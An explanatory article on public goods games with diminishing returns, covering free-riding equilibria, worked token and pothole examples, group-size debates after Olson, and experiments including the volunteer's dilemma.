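# Public goods games with diminishing returns: free-riding, provision and the evidence from experiments

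## What is a public goods game with diminishing returns?

A public goods game models a group in which each member decides how much to give towards something they will all enjoy. In a game with diminishing returns, each further contribution adds less than the one before. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, give the example of a pothole in a middle-class part of a city, where residents can telephone city hall to complain. The first call makes the chance of a repair .4. A second raises it to .7, a third to .8, and the next three to .85, .88 and .90. Each later call adds very little. Picnics are similar. Finding a good spot and telling everyone when to come secures half the fun, food adds another sizeable share, and each extra piece of game equipment adds a little less. Sociologists call a benefit of this shape decelerating, and economists call it concave.

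The mended road is a public good because everyone in the neighbourhood enjoys it, whether or not they picked up the phone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Goods*, economists usually define such goods by two properties. The first is that one person's enjoyment takes nothing away from anyone else's, which is true of a symphony but not of a grain of rice. The second is that nobody can keep others from enjoying the good. A man who pays for a streetlight, for example, cannot stop his neighbour from benefiting. Such goods tempt people to free-ride, which means to enjoy the good while contributing nothing, or less than their share.

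Suppose that fifty households live near the pothole, that a repair is worth $20 to each of them, and that a call costs the caller $7 in time and irritation. The first call brings its caller .4 × $20, or $8, so it is worth making. A second call would bring its caller only $6, which is less than it costs. One household calling while the other forty-nine stay silent is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The neighbourhood as a whole would gain from more calls, since the second would be worth $300 to the fifty households together, and even the sixth would be worth $20. The efficient level, meaning the total contribution that maximizes the group's summed payoff, is therefore at least six calls.

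The lone caller comes out $1 ahead and each silent neighbour $8 ahead. Calling is still in her interest, because she would have gained nothing if she hadn't called. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, show more generally that within any mixed group, those who give nothing do better than those who give, yet giving can still be in a person's own interest.

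### The linear game

Most theory and laboratory work start from a simpler game, in which every contribution adds the same amount. Ledyard (1993) describes a bare version in *Public Goods*, a survey of the experiments. Four students sit at a table with $5 each. Each puts anything from $0 to $5 into an envelope, without discussion, and the experimenter adds up the money, doubles it and divides it equally among the four. Each dollar contributed gives 50 cents back to the student who put it in and $1.50 in total to the other three.

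The same game with four players and 20 tokens each has the payoff

payoff = 20 − g + 0.5G,

where g is the player's own gift and G is the total from all four. The 0.5 is the marginal return: what one more unit contributed to the good pays back to the contributor. Giving a token costs 1 and brings back 0.5, and this is so whether the others have put in nothing or everything they have. Giving nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. If all four follow it, each ends with the 20 tokens they started with. If all four give everything, the pot holds 80 and each ends with 40. But a player who keeps everything while the other three give everything ends with 50, and leaves them with 30 each.

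The conflict between player and group exists only when the marginal return lies between 1/n and 1, where n is the number of players (Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund, *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory*). With four players and a return below 0.25, the whole group would gain less from a contributed token than its owner would from keeping it. With a return above 1, each player would gain by giving, so there would be no dilemma. Ledyard puts typical giving in these experiments at 40% to 60% of the group's optimum.

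When the return is constant, a player's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, so either everyone contributes or no one does. Oliver and colleagues illustrate this with a linear version of the pothole example, in which every call raises the chance of repair by .02. At the prices above, a call is worth 40 cents to the caller and costs $7, so nobody calls, even though fifty calls would make the repair certain and each would be worth $20 to the neighbourhood. If a call cost only 30 cents, all fifty households would call.

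Oliver and colleagues thought linear public goods were "not very common in collective action". Archetti (2018), in *How to Analyze Models of Nonlinear Public Goods*, notes that public goods in biology often have nonlinear effects. Hauert and McAvoy think linear ones are probably the exception in nature, citing cases from yeast cells breaking down sucrose to cooperative hunting and fisheries. The linear game's appeal is practical because, as Menietti and colleagues remark, it is simple and easy to explain to participants.

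### The same players with diminishing returns

Keep the four players and their 20 tokens, and replace the constant return with a benefit that tails off. Each player now earns

payoff = 20 − g + v(G), with v(G) = 1.25G − G²/128.

The term 1.25G on its own would give a linear game with a very high return. The deduction G²/128 is tiny when the pot is nearly empty, but it grows with the square of the total, so it cancels a growing share of each new token's benefit. At G = 80, when the players have given all they have, the curve is level, and v stays flat for any larger total. Each token kept is always worth one, so only the public good has diminishing returns. Economists call this kind of payoff quasi-linear.

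If all four give the same amount, the results are as follows.

| Total given, G | Gift of each player | Tokens each player keeps | Benefit to each player, v(G) | Payoff of each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| 64 | 16 | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The first 16 tokens bring every player a benefit of 18, the next 48 bring 30 more, and the last 16 bring only 2 more. When the total goes from 64 to 80, each player gives up four tokens for a benefit worth two, so the payoff drops from 52 to 50. The efficient total is therefore 64, whereas in the linear game it was everything the players had. This matters for interpreting experiments, because with diminishing returns a group can give too much as well as too little. Self-interested players stop at a total of 16, which leaves them better off than if nobody had given, but well below 52.

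Giving nothing is no longer a dominant strategy, because a token returns about 1.24 to its giver when the pot is empty and about 0.24 when the pot already holds 64. A player's best choice now depends on how much the others give. There is still a free-rider problem, which *The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates with policing. Someone may have good reason to avoid paying for a police service that millions of others support, but might gain by joining a local vigilante group in a place with no police. The entry also notes that nobody can free-ride on a good that nobody produces. This is the situation in the equilibrium of the linear game, where the pot is empty. Diminishing returns make it possible for some players to supply part of the good while others enjoy it for free.

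The quadratic formula is used for convenience, and researchers have also modelled diminishing returns in other ways. In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026), each player either contributes or does not. The first contributor adds a benefit b to the pool, the second adds δb, the third δ²b, and so on. Returns are constant when δ is 1, as in the linear game, increasing when δ is above 1, and diminishing when it is below 1. With b = 1 and δ = 0.5, the total benefit runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and never reaches 2. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) uses the benefit b(1 − exp(−βτ)), where τ is the amount invested and β sets how fast the benefit levels off. This extends the diminishing-returns curve of the first model to contributions of any size, because each further unit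 closes the same fraction of the remaining gap below the ceiling b. Both diminishing-returns curves saturate, meaning that contributions beyond some total add almost nothing. A concave benefit need not saturate, however. The square root of the total, for example, rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling.

### Concave benefits, rising costs and thresholds

The term "nonlinear public goods game" covers games that can give players quite different incentives. Menietti and colleagues distinguish two of them. Experimenters often want an interior equilibrium, in which players give some of their money but not all of it, and they can get one by making either the benefit from the public good or the private payoff nonlinear. Isaac and Walker (1998) used a quadratic formula for the benefit from the public good. Keser (1996) kept that benefit linear and changed the private payoff, so that each additional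 token costs a player more to give. A diminishing return on money kept has the same effect, because the first tokens a player gives up are the ones worth least to keep.

The two designs can look similar. Suppose each token in the pot is worth 0.5 to each of the four players, as in the linear game, and giving g tokens costs the giver g²/16. The fourth token costs about 0.44 and the fifth about 0.56, so a self-interested player gives four, and the group's total is 16. Each token is worth 2 to the group. A player's sixteenth token costs about 1.94 and the seventeenth about 2.06, so the efficient gift is 16 tokens each, or 64 in all. Both totals are the same as in the game with the concave benefit.

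Yet the incentives differ. With rising costs, giving four tokens is a dominant strategy, because the calculation above doesn't depend on what the others give. With a concave benefit, an additional token is worth less to everybody when the group gives more, so a self-interested player has a reason to give less when others give more. Rising costs create no such reason, so an experiment that uses them is weak evidence about whether people respond this way. Sefton and Steinberg (1996) ran both designs with the equilibrium at 25% of each player's endowment, so the two can be compared directly.

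Oliver and colleagues say in a footnote that one could recast diminishing returns as rising costs, with early contributions costing less than later ones, and reach the same general conclusions. This is right if the cost rises with the group's total contribution, as when volunteers collecting signatures visit the friendly streets first and leave the hard ones for whoever comes later. It does not apply to the laboratory design, where the cost rises with a player's own contribution and does not depend on anyone else's.

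Threshold games, which Ledyard describes, are a separate case because the group gets nothing until its contributions reach a set total, and then gets the whole good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally, so neither would pay for it alone. Suppose each can contribute a half share of 75. If both contribute, neither gains by pulling out, since that would save 75 but lose a station worth 100. If neither contributes, 75 from one of them would buy nothing. Both situations are Nash equilibria, so a group can remain at zero contributions even when a better equilibrium is possible. This result depends on the rules, because in the Encyclopedia's own version a lone contributor has to cover the full 150, and each does best to leave the bill to the other.

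Most threshold goods do not have diminishing returns, because the contributions that reach the target are worth far more than the early ones. The exception is a threshold of one, where the first contribution provides the full benefit and later ones add nothing. This is the most extreme case of diminishing returns.

An S-shaped benefit rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off, so it has increasing returns followed by diminishing returns. Oliver and colleagues give the example of a pothole in a poor neighbourhood with little political clout, where the chance of repair follows the early part of such a curve. The first twenty calls raise the chance to only .01, the next twenty raise it to .1, and the next twenty raise it to .9. The curve for their middle-class pothole lacks the slow start. Growth factors, which cells release to make themselves and their neighbours multiply, probably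 have S-shaped benefits too, according to *Dynamics of growth factor production in monolayers of cancer cells*.

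## How much do self-interested players contribute, and who free-rides?

A self-interested player in the four-player game above compares the cost of one more token with what that token brings back. The cost is always 1. The return is v′(G), the slope of the benefit curve at the current total:

v′(G) = 1.25 − G/64.

The slope starts at 1.25 and falls by 1/64 with every token in the pot. A player gains by giving while the slope is above 1, and stops when

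v′(G) = 1, which happens at G = 16.

A token also brings v′(G) to each of the other players, so its return to a group of n players is n·v′(G). The group gains from further giving until

n·v′(G) = 1.

With four players, the slope has to fall to 0.25, which happens at G = 64. Between 16 and 64, a further token returns less to its giver than it costs, but the group as a whole gains. At a total of 40, for example, one more token returns 0.625 to the giver and 2.5 to the group.

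In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies the same rule to programmers and administrators who keep a computer system running. Each extra hour of work makes the system more reliable, but by less than the hour before. A self-interested programmer works until the value she places on a working system, multiplied by the gain in reliability from one more hour, only just makes up for the effort of that hour. She ignores what the extra reliability is worth to her colleagues, so the team always puts in too little effort.

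### Many ways to divide the same total

The stopping rule depends on the total in the pot and not on the player's own gift. If the other three players have given 12 tokens, a self-interested player adds 4. If they have given 10, she adds 6, and if they have given 16 or more, she adds nothing. Her best response, meaning the contribution that earns her most given what the others contribute, is therefore

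g = 16 − (what the others give), or 0 if that is negative.

A self-interested player gives one token less for each additional token the others give. Economists call contributions strategic substitutes when, as here, a player gains less from giving another token if the others give more.

Any division of the 16 tokens is therefore a Nash equilibrium, so self-interest determines how much this group gives but not who gives it. All four players can give 4 each, two can give 10 and 6 while the others give nothing, or one can give all 16. The four payoffs add up to 136 in each case, but equal gifts leave everyone with 34, while a lone giver ends with 22 and the three free-riders with 38 each. The lone giver would still lose by stopping, since an empty pot would leave her with 20.

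The players also need to guess correctly what the others will give. If each expected the rest to give nothing, each would give 16 and the total would be 64, which happens to be the efficient level. If each expected the others to supply 16 between them, nobody would give anything. Neither outcome is an equilibrium, because players who saw the total would want to change their gifts. When players move in turn, the first mover can settle how the contributions are divided.

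The rising-cost version of the game avoids this problem. Giving four tokens is a dominant strategy there, so players don't need to guess what others will give, and nobody can get others to give more by giving less.

With a concave benefit, even the total can vary if players do not all benefit from one another's contributions. In Bramoullé and Kranton's game, players are linked in a network and benefit only from their own contributions and those of their neighbours. Pandit and Kulkarni (2016), in *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks*, compare the game's equilibria. In one type, some players contribute what they would if they were alone, and the rest free-ride. No two contributors are neighbours, and every free-rider has at least one contributor as a neighbour.

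Suppose three of the players in the running example are each linked to the fourth but not to one another. In one equilibrium, the central player gives 16 and the outer three give nothing. In another, each outer player gives 16 and the central player gives nothing, for a total of 48. The group's summed payoff is slightly lower in the second equilibrium, at 128 instead of 136, because a token from an outer player benefits only two people. Pandit and Kulkarni prove that, in networks without loops, the flatter the benefit curve is beyond the amount a lone player would give, the closer the equilibrium of this type with the fewest givers comes to being the best one for the group.

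### Unequal valuations

Equal sharing is an equilibrium of the original game only because all four players value the good equally. Suppose one of them, Ann, values it 5% more, so her benefit is 1.05·v(G). She stops giving when 1.05·v′(G) = 1, at a total of about 19. The others still stop at 16. Ann will top the pot up to 19 if the others leave it below that, and the others have no reason to give once it holds more than 16. In the only equilibrium, Ann gives 19 tokens and the other three give nothing.

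Ann ends with about 23 and each of the others with about 41. When all four valued the good equally and shared the cost, each had 34. A small difference in taste removes all the equilibria in which players share the cost, and the player who values the good most gets the lowest payoff. The difference hardly changes what would be best for the group, since the efficient total rises only from 64 to 64.2.

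Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The great are the members with the largest stake in the good, and the small are those who leave them to provide it. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, calls this Olson's "exploitation" hypothesis. "Exploitation" is a little misleading, because nobody forces Ann to give and she would be worse off if the pot were empty.

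Varian proves more generally that when players' costs differ as well as their valuations, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. This person need not be the one with the lowest cost. Suppose that a working system is worth 3 to one programmer, whose effort costs 2 per unit, and 1 to a second, whose effort costs 1 per unit. The first has the higher ratio, 1.5 against 1, so she does everything, even though the second could do the same work at half the cost. She also does less than would be best for the group.

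Ann can supply the whole good only because she has enough tokens. If she had just 10, she would give all of them, and the other three would supply the remaining 6, split among them in some way. The result also depends on the quasi-linear payoff, which means that Ann values her last token no more than her first, even after giving away the other 19. Most people would become more reluctant to give as their money ran out, which changes who contributes.

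### When money kept also has diminishing value

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian analysed the more general case in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). In their model, each person divides their income between private spending and gifts to a public good. Each extra unit of money, like each extra unit of the public good, can be worth less than the last. The main assumption is that private spending and the public good are both normal goods, meaning that a person with a higher income would want more of each.

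Gifts from other people then work like extra income. Someone who finds 12 tokens already in the pot is better off than if it were empty, and she wants to spend part of this gain on herself and part on a larger public good. She therefore reduces her own gift, but by less than 12 tokens. Her best response still falls when others give more, but by less than one token for each extra token they give.

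A simple example is a game in which a player's payoff is the number of tokens kept multiplied by the total in the pot:

payoff = (20 − g) × G.

Giving slightly more raises the product as long as the player keeps more than the pot holds. The best response is to give 10 tokens minus half of what the others give in total. With four players, everyone gives 4 and keeps 16, and the pot also holds 16. The total is the same as in the running example, but equal sharing is now the only equilibrium. If one player gave all 16, she would have 4 left and would want to give less, while the other three would have 20 each and would want to give some.

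The equilibrium is unique. As the total grows, each contributor wants to keep more money, so players are willing to give less. In equilibrium their gifts must add up to the total, and an amount that falls as the total rises can equal the total only once. In the example, each player wants to keep as much as the pot holds, so the four together are willing to give 4 × (20 − G), which equals G only when G is 16.

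The quasi-linear game passes part of this test. Every player would give everything if the total, G, were below 16 and nothing if it were above 16. The gifts players are willing to make drop from 80 to 0 at G = 16, so the total is unique but its division among players is not. This fits Peter Lee U's finding in *Private-gift equilibria in the private provision of public goods* that the total remains unique if only the private good is normal.

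Richard Hirth and Clive Fraser independently suggested that the original theorem on the uniqueness of equilibrium was correct but its proof was not. In *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1992) replied with a more transparent proof, and said they preferred to see the first one as "unduly opaque rather than wrong". The new proof confirms that both the total contribution and the set of contributors are unique.

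The general model also changes the outcome for rich and poor players. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, prove that when people have the same tastes but different incomes, only those above a certain income contribute. All the contributors end up with the same amount of money for private spending, and so with the same payoff. Suppose that the four players in the last example have 40, 20, 10 and 10 tokens. The richest gives 20 and the others give nothing. She then has 20 tokens left, as many as the second player, and both have a payoff of 400. The two poorest players have 200 each.

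The richest player has thus lost her whole advantage over the second, but she is no worse off than any free-rider. Ann, by contrast, ended up well below everyone else. With equal tastes, free-riding narrows the gap between rich and poor without reversing it. Both the reversal and the extreme sensitivity to small differences came from combining unequal tastes with money of constant value. (The levelling of incomes has a further consequence for taxes, which can leave the total unchanged if they fall only on contributors.)

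The general model also leads to an extreme prediction in large groups. Faias and colleagues cite a proof by Andreoni (1988) that only the richest people contribute when there are many potential contributors. But the vast majority of US households make significant charitable contributions, as Menietti and colleagues note. So although the general model avoids the knife-edge of the quasi-linear case, it leaves out something important about charity.

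### Does a larger group provide more?

Suppose the running example has eight players instead of four. The equilibrium total is still 16, because the condition v′(G) = 1 does not depend on the number of players. The efficient total rises to 72, the solution to 8·v′(G) = 1, because each token now benefits eight people. Varian shows that, for identical players in general, the equilibrium total stays constant as the group grows, while the efficient total increases.

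If all eight players contribute equally, each gives 2 tokens and ends with 36, compared with 34 in the group of four, because more people share the cost of the same good. But each would have 60.5 at the efficient total, so the loss from free-riding is 24.5 per person, compared with 18 in the group of four.

Olson was more pessimistic about large groups, arguing that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". Chamberlin separates two claims in Olson's work, that larger groups fall further short of the efficient level and that they provide less of the good in absolute terms. The running example supports only the first.

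Whether the second claim holds depends on what else changes when people join. The table gives equilibrium totals for five versions of the game. In each, the total is 16 tokens when there are four players.

| Version of the game | 4 players | 8 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave benefit, which every player enjoys in full | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Concave benefit, which the players have to divide | 16 | 0 | 0 |
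| Payoff equal to tokens kept times the total given | 16 | 17.8 | 19.8 |
| Rising cost of giving; each token is worth 0.5 to every player | 16 | 32 | 400 |
| Rising cost of giving; each token is worth 2, which the players divide | 16 | 16 | 16 |

In his reply to Olson, which concerns the first three rows, Chamberlin identifies two opposing effects of group size. One is congestion, in which newcomers reduce what existing members get from the good. In the second row, each of n players receives 4v(G)/n, which equals the original benefit when n is 4. With eight players, the first token returns only 0.625 to its giver, so nobody gives. Chamberlin calls such goods "exclusive" and concludes that larger groups provide less of them.

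The income effect works as in Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's model. When more people give, each contributor is better off and spends part of the gain on the good, so contributors do not fully offset the newcomers' gifts. In the third row the total therefore rises with the number of players, though it never reaches 20. Chamberlin concludes that larger groups provide more of an "inclusive" good, meaning one that newcomers can enjoy without reducing anyone else's benefit. He also points out that Olson left out income effects and assumed that each player gives one unit less for every extra unit given by others. On that assumption, the amount of an inclusive good stays the same as the group grows, as in the first row. Olson's claim about absolute amounts therefore holds only with congestion, when newcomers reduce others' benefit from the good.

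### Costs, resources and unusual members

Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, make a similar point in terms of cost. A good has jointness of supply if it costs the same however many people enjoy it, and the standard example is a bridge. At the other extreme, they imagine a university department whose members must share every computer terminal equally. If a terminal costs $500, a member of a ten-person department would have to value full access at more than $5,000 to make buying one worthwhile. In a department of 100, she would have to value it at more than $50,000. Olson's argument holds here because a larger group needs more terminals.

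Oliver and Marwell think few collective goods are like this, because most goods whose cost rises in proportion to the number of users are easy to withhold from people who don't pay. They had to invent a sharing rule for their example. Political campaigns are closer to the bridge. A tax loophole that benefits a thousand companies costs taxpayers more than one that benefits a single company, but the lobbying may cost the same. The lobbyists pay only for the lobbying, so they have no reason to hold back, however many other companies benefit.

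Olson could answer that large groups tend to want expensive goods. He proposed, as an empirical hypothesis, that such goods cost more than any one member's small share of the benefit. Oliver and Marwell agree that many goods are too expensive for anyone to provide alone, but they attribute the failure to the price, not the number of people who would benefit. A small group that wanted the same good at the same price would also fail to provide it.

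Their own argument for large groups depends on differences between people. Suppose a computer centre can join an international network only if one user pays the entire fee, and one user in 100 is willing and able to do so. A centre with 10 users has about a 10% chance of having such a user. The chance is about 60% with 100 users and close to 100% with 1,000.

Large groups may need fewer contributors than small ones. In another of Oliver and Marwell's examples, the users of a computer want to buy a $125 program, and the average user is willing to give $5. If all users are alike, 25 of them have to contribute, whatever the size of the group. If a few are willing to give much more than the average, the minimum falls to 15 people in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000, because larger groups contain more unusually generous or wealthy users. These people still have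 to find one another and coordinate, which Oliver and Marwell think is feasible when they already belong to the same social circles.

The program and the network connection are threshold goods, but for the same reason, the total given to a good with diminishing returns can also rise with group size if people differ, even in the quasi-linear game. Suppose that one person in 100 values the good in the running example as much as Ann does. A group of four has only about a 4% chance of including such a person, so it usually gives 16. A group of 1,000 almost certainly includes one and gives 19. Varian draws the same conclusion about costs. In his model, the worker with the lowest costs determines how reliable the system is, and that worker's costs are likely to be lower in a large team than in a small one.

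Oliver and Marwell also cite field studies. Spilerman found that the riots of the 1960s were more likely where the Black population was larger, and Scott and El-Assal found that student body size was the only significant predictor of campus disturbances. These findings are evidence against the idea that large groups do not act, but weaker evidence about free-riding, because a large population can produce more protests even if each member is less likely to take part. They also do not show whether later participants added less than earlier ones.

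### Rising costs and divided prizes

Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, challenge Olson even where his case looks strongest, which is when a group's members have to divide the prize. In their model, several groups compete to influence a decision. A group's chance of winning is its share of all groups' total effort, so further effort from one group has diminishing returns. The prize can have a public part, which every member of the winning group enjoys in full, and a private part, which the members split equally.

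Whether a larger group has a better chance of winning depends on how fast the cost of effort rises. Esteban and Ray measure this by the elasticity of marginal cost, which is the percentage increase in the cost of one more unit of effort when a person's effort rises by 1%. It is 0 if every unit of effort costs the same and 1 if total cost grows with the square of effort. A larger group has a better chance if this elasticity and the share of the prize's value to a member that is public add up to more than 1. If the elasticity alone is above 1, this holds even when the prize is entirely private.

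The last row of the table is the borderline case. When the group doubles, each member's share of the return halves. With a quadratic cost, each member also halves their gift, so the total stays the same. If the cost rises faster than quadratically, members reduce their gifts by less than half and the total increases. Only a constant cost per unit combined with a fully private prize guarantees Olson's result for groups of every size.

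Esteban and Ray argue that costs usually rise. A person who has already spent many hours on a campaign has fewer left for everything else. Money also becomes harder to spare, unless people can borrow freely. They therefore expect poorer people, who contribute time, to form broad campaigns, and richer people, who contribute money, to form narrower lobbies. They support this with informal observations but do not test it. Their result concerns a group's chance of success, not its members' welfare. If the prize is entirely private, members of a larger group get lower payoffs, even when their group is more likely to win.

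### Experiments on group size

Very few experiments have tested these predictions with a concave benefit. *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence* (Guttman, 1986) reports the only one that Menietti and colleagues describe as varying group size. The benefit followed a root function, and Guttman also varied whether players valued the good equally. When they did, groups gave substantially more than the equilibrium amount.

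Guttman also found that people gave more when others gave more, whereas a self-interested player with a concave benefit should give less. Combined contributions followed a U-shaped path over time. Guttman interprets the results as evidence against the Cournot theory, in which each player takes the others' gifts as given, and in favour of a theory in which players try to influence one another. The prediction that total contributions stay constant as a group grows assumes that existing members cut back when newcomers give. If they match the newcomers' gifts instead, the total could rise. One experiment cannot establish how much it would rise, or whether it would also rise in groups of 40 or 100.

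Experimenters have studied groups that large in the linear game. *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1991) reports tests with 4, 10, 40 and 100 participants, and the results contradicted the prevailing pessimism about large groups. But if the marginal return in a linear game is below 1, self-interested players give nothing, whatever the group's size. Such a test can show whether large groups are more or less generous than small ones, but not whether people give less because others have already supplied the most valuable part of the good.

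## What happens when one or a few contributors are enough?

A resident can either call city hall about a pothole or not call. When contributions are yes-or-no like this, players can't split a small total equally among themselves, and an equilibrium may require some of them to contribute while the rest free-ride.

The discount model that Llabrés and colleagues use describes such a game. The k-th contributor adds b·δ^(k−1) to a common pool, which the n players share equally, whether or not they contributed. Each contributor pays a cost c. With m contributors the pool holds

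b(1 + δ + … + δ^(m−1)) = b(1 − δ^m)/(1 − δ).

A player who joins k others adds b·δ^k to the pool and gets back one nth of it. She gains by contributing if

b·δ^k/n > c.

When δ is below 1, the left side shrinks as k grows, so contributing is most attractive when nobody else contributes and least attractive when everybody else does. If nobody else contributes, a player's own return from contributing is b/n, so zero contribution is stable as long as b/c is at most n. If the other n − 1 players all contribute, her return falls to b·δ^(n−1)/n, so full contribution is stable only if b/c is at least n/δ^(n−1).

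In *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026) give the same two thresholds for a game played once and note that both rise with group size. The first rises because more people share the pool. The second rises much faster because the last contribution also adds less in a larger group. With δ = 0.7, the second threshold is about 21 for five players and about 248 for ten. In the linear game, δ is 1 and both thresholds equal n.

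### Two contributors out of five

With five players, b = 8, c = 1 and δ = 0.7, the ratio b/c is 8. This lies between the thresholds of 5 and 20.8, so neither universal contribution nor universal free-riding is stable.

| Number of contributors | Added to the pool by the last one | Her own share of that | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
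| 1 | 8 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 5.60 | 1.12 | 1.72 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 3.92 | 0.78 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 0.55 | 3.05 | 4.05 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 0.38 | 3.44 | – |

The second contributor gets back 1.12 for a cost of 1, but a third would get back only 0.78. So exactly two players contribute in a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody chooses at random. Any two players can be the contributors, so there are ten such equilibria.

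The group would gain from all five contributions, since even the fifth adds 1.92 to the pool and costs 1. If everyone contributed, each player would end with 3.44, more than even the free-riders' 2.72 when only two contribute. But a free-rider still has no reason to become the third contributor, because their payoff would fall to 2.50.

The free-rider problem in this example comes entirely from diminishing returns. If each contribution added the full 8, as in a linear game, every player would get back 1.60 for each 1 spent, and all five would contribute.

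### Competing to be a free-rider

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if all contributed. The discount model is a prisoner's dilemma when b/c is between about 1.8 and 5. At a ratio of 8, a player does better by free-riding if at least two others contribute, and by contributing if fewer do.

The players therefore agree that two of them should contribute, but each wants to be one of the other three. A player who can credibly commit to not contributing, for instance by leaving town, benefits because the remaining four still have reason to supply two contributors. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same commitment would gain her nothing, because the others would not contribute anyway.

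Llabrés and colleagues call the game between the two thresholds a many-player version of the snowdrift game, in which a snowdrift blocks two drivers. Each hopes the other will shovel but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In an open textbook, Runestone Academy compares a closely related game to Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

An agreement can also be easier to keep here than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player who promises to contribute has a reason to break the promise. If the five players in the example draw up a rota that names two of them, neither of the two gains by dropping out and none of the other three gains by joining. The rota needs no enforcement, although it leaves the group well short of the five contributions that would be best for it.

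### Leaving the choice to chance

Without a rota, five identical strangers have no basis for deciding which two should contribute. As is common in such cases, Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, look for symmetric mixed equilibria, in which each player contributes with the same probability p.

A player is willing to leave her choice to chance only if contributing and free-riding pay the same on average. Each of the other n − 1 players multiplies the return on her contribution by δ if they contribute and leaves it unchanged if they don't, which on average multiplies it by 1 − p(1 − δ). The two options pay the same when

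(b/n) × (1 − p(1 − δ))^(n−1) = c.

In the example this becomes 1.6 × (1 − 0.3p)^4 = 1, and the solution is p = 0.37.

On average 1.85 players contribute, which is close to two, but the number varies a good deal. Exactly two contribute only 34% of the time, and nobody contributes 10% of the time. Each player can expect a payoff of 2.00, compared with an average of 2.32 when two players contribute for certain. (In models of evolving populations, 37% is also the share of contributors at which the population settles.)

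### When one volunteer is enough

The smaller δ is, the less the second contributor adds. At δ = 0, one contribution provides the whole good. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced this game in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Holt (2005), in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*, gives the example of the UN Security Council, where several major countries may want to block a small country's proposal, but each would prefer that another cast the unpopular veto.

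Everyone receives V if at least one player volunteers, and nothing otherwise. Each volunteer gives up c, which is less than V. V stays the same for each player however many there are, unlike the pool in the discount model, so the good is not congested. In a pure equilibrium, exactly one player volunteers and the others free-ride.

For the symmetric mixed equilibrium, a volunteer gets V − c for certain. A player who stays out gets V unless all the others stay out too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). The two choices pay the same when

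V − c = V × (1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)),

so that (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/V, and therefore

p = 1 − (c/V)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that a given player volunteers falls as the group grows, since there are more others who might step in. With c/V = 0.25, it is 75% in a pair and 37% in a group of four. Less obviously, the chance that nobody volunteers rises, from about 6% in a pair to 16% in a group of four.

This is because a player in a group of any size is indifferent only if the chance that all the *others* stay out is c/V, or 25%. The good fails only if she stays out too. In a pair she does so 25% of the time, so the chance of failure is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. In a group of four she does so 63% of the time, so the chance is 0.25 × 0.63, or about 16%. In a very large group she almost always stays out, so the chance approaches 25%.

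Nöldeke and Peña note that each player's expected payoff is V − c at every group size. A player would get the same by volunteering every time, so the chance to free-ride gains her nothing on average. When one player volunteers for certain, she gets V − c and all the others get V.

Larger groups are therefore less likely to obtain the good, as Olson claimed, even without congestion. This happens only because the players fail to coordinate. If they could agree on a volunteer, a group of a hundred would be as certain to get the good as a pair.

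Nöldeke and Peña extend the analysis to goods that need k > 1 contributors, where contributors get no refund if there are too few of them. A player's contribution matters only if exactly k − 1 others contribute, and in a mixed equilibrium the probability of this equals c/V. Because these are threshold games, there is also always an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. They prove that in the best symmetric equilibrium, larger groups are less likely to obtain the good and their members have lower expected payoffs. If the good needs two contributors and contributing costs a fifth of what the good is worth to one player, the probability of success is about 91% in a group of four and 81% in a group of eight.

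### Do larger groups fail more often in experiments?

Research on this question began with emergencies. Early reports of the murder of Kitty Genovese in 1964 described almost 40 neighbours who watched without calling the police. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) recounts that later research found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, but that by then the story had prompted psychologists to study bystanders. Darley and Latané (1968) staged a seizure in groups of two, three and six, and found that people were less likely to report it when more others were present. Each group contained only one real subject, so the experiment could measure how often an individual helped, but not how often nobody in a group did.

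Franzen (1995) studied the question in a game with money, using a questionnaire with 203 participants, in which volunteering cost half the benefit. According to Holt, 65% volunteered in groups of two, 43% in groups of five and 25% in groups of seven. In larger groups the rate stopped falling and varied between 20% and 35%, even in groups of 101, where the equilibrium rate is below 1%. Holt lists the share of groups with no volunteer as 12% for pairs and zero for groups of 21 or more, whereas the equilibrium predicts a rise from 25% to almost 50%. Franzen assigned participants to groups only after they had decided, and the listed failure rates match those calculated from the individual rates, so they are probably estimates and not counts of groups that failed.

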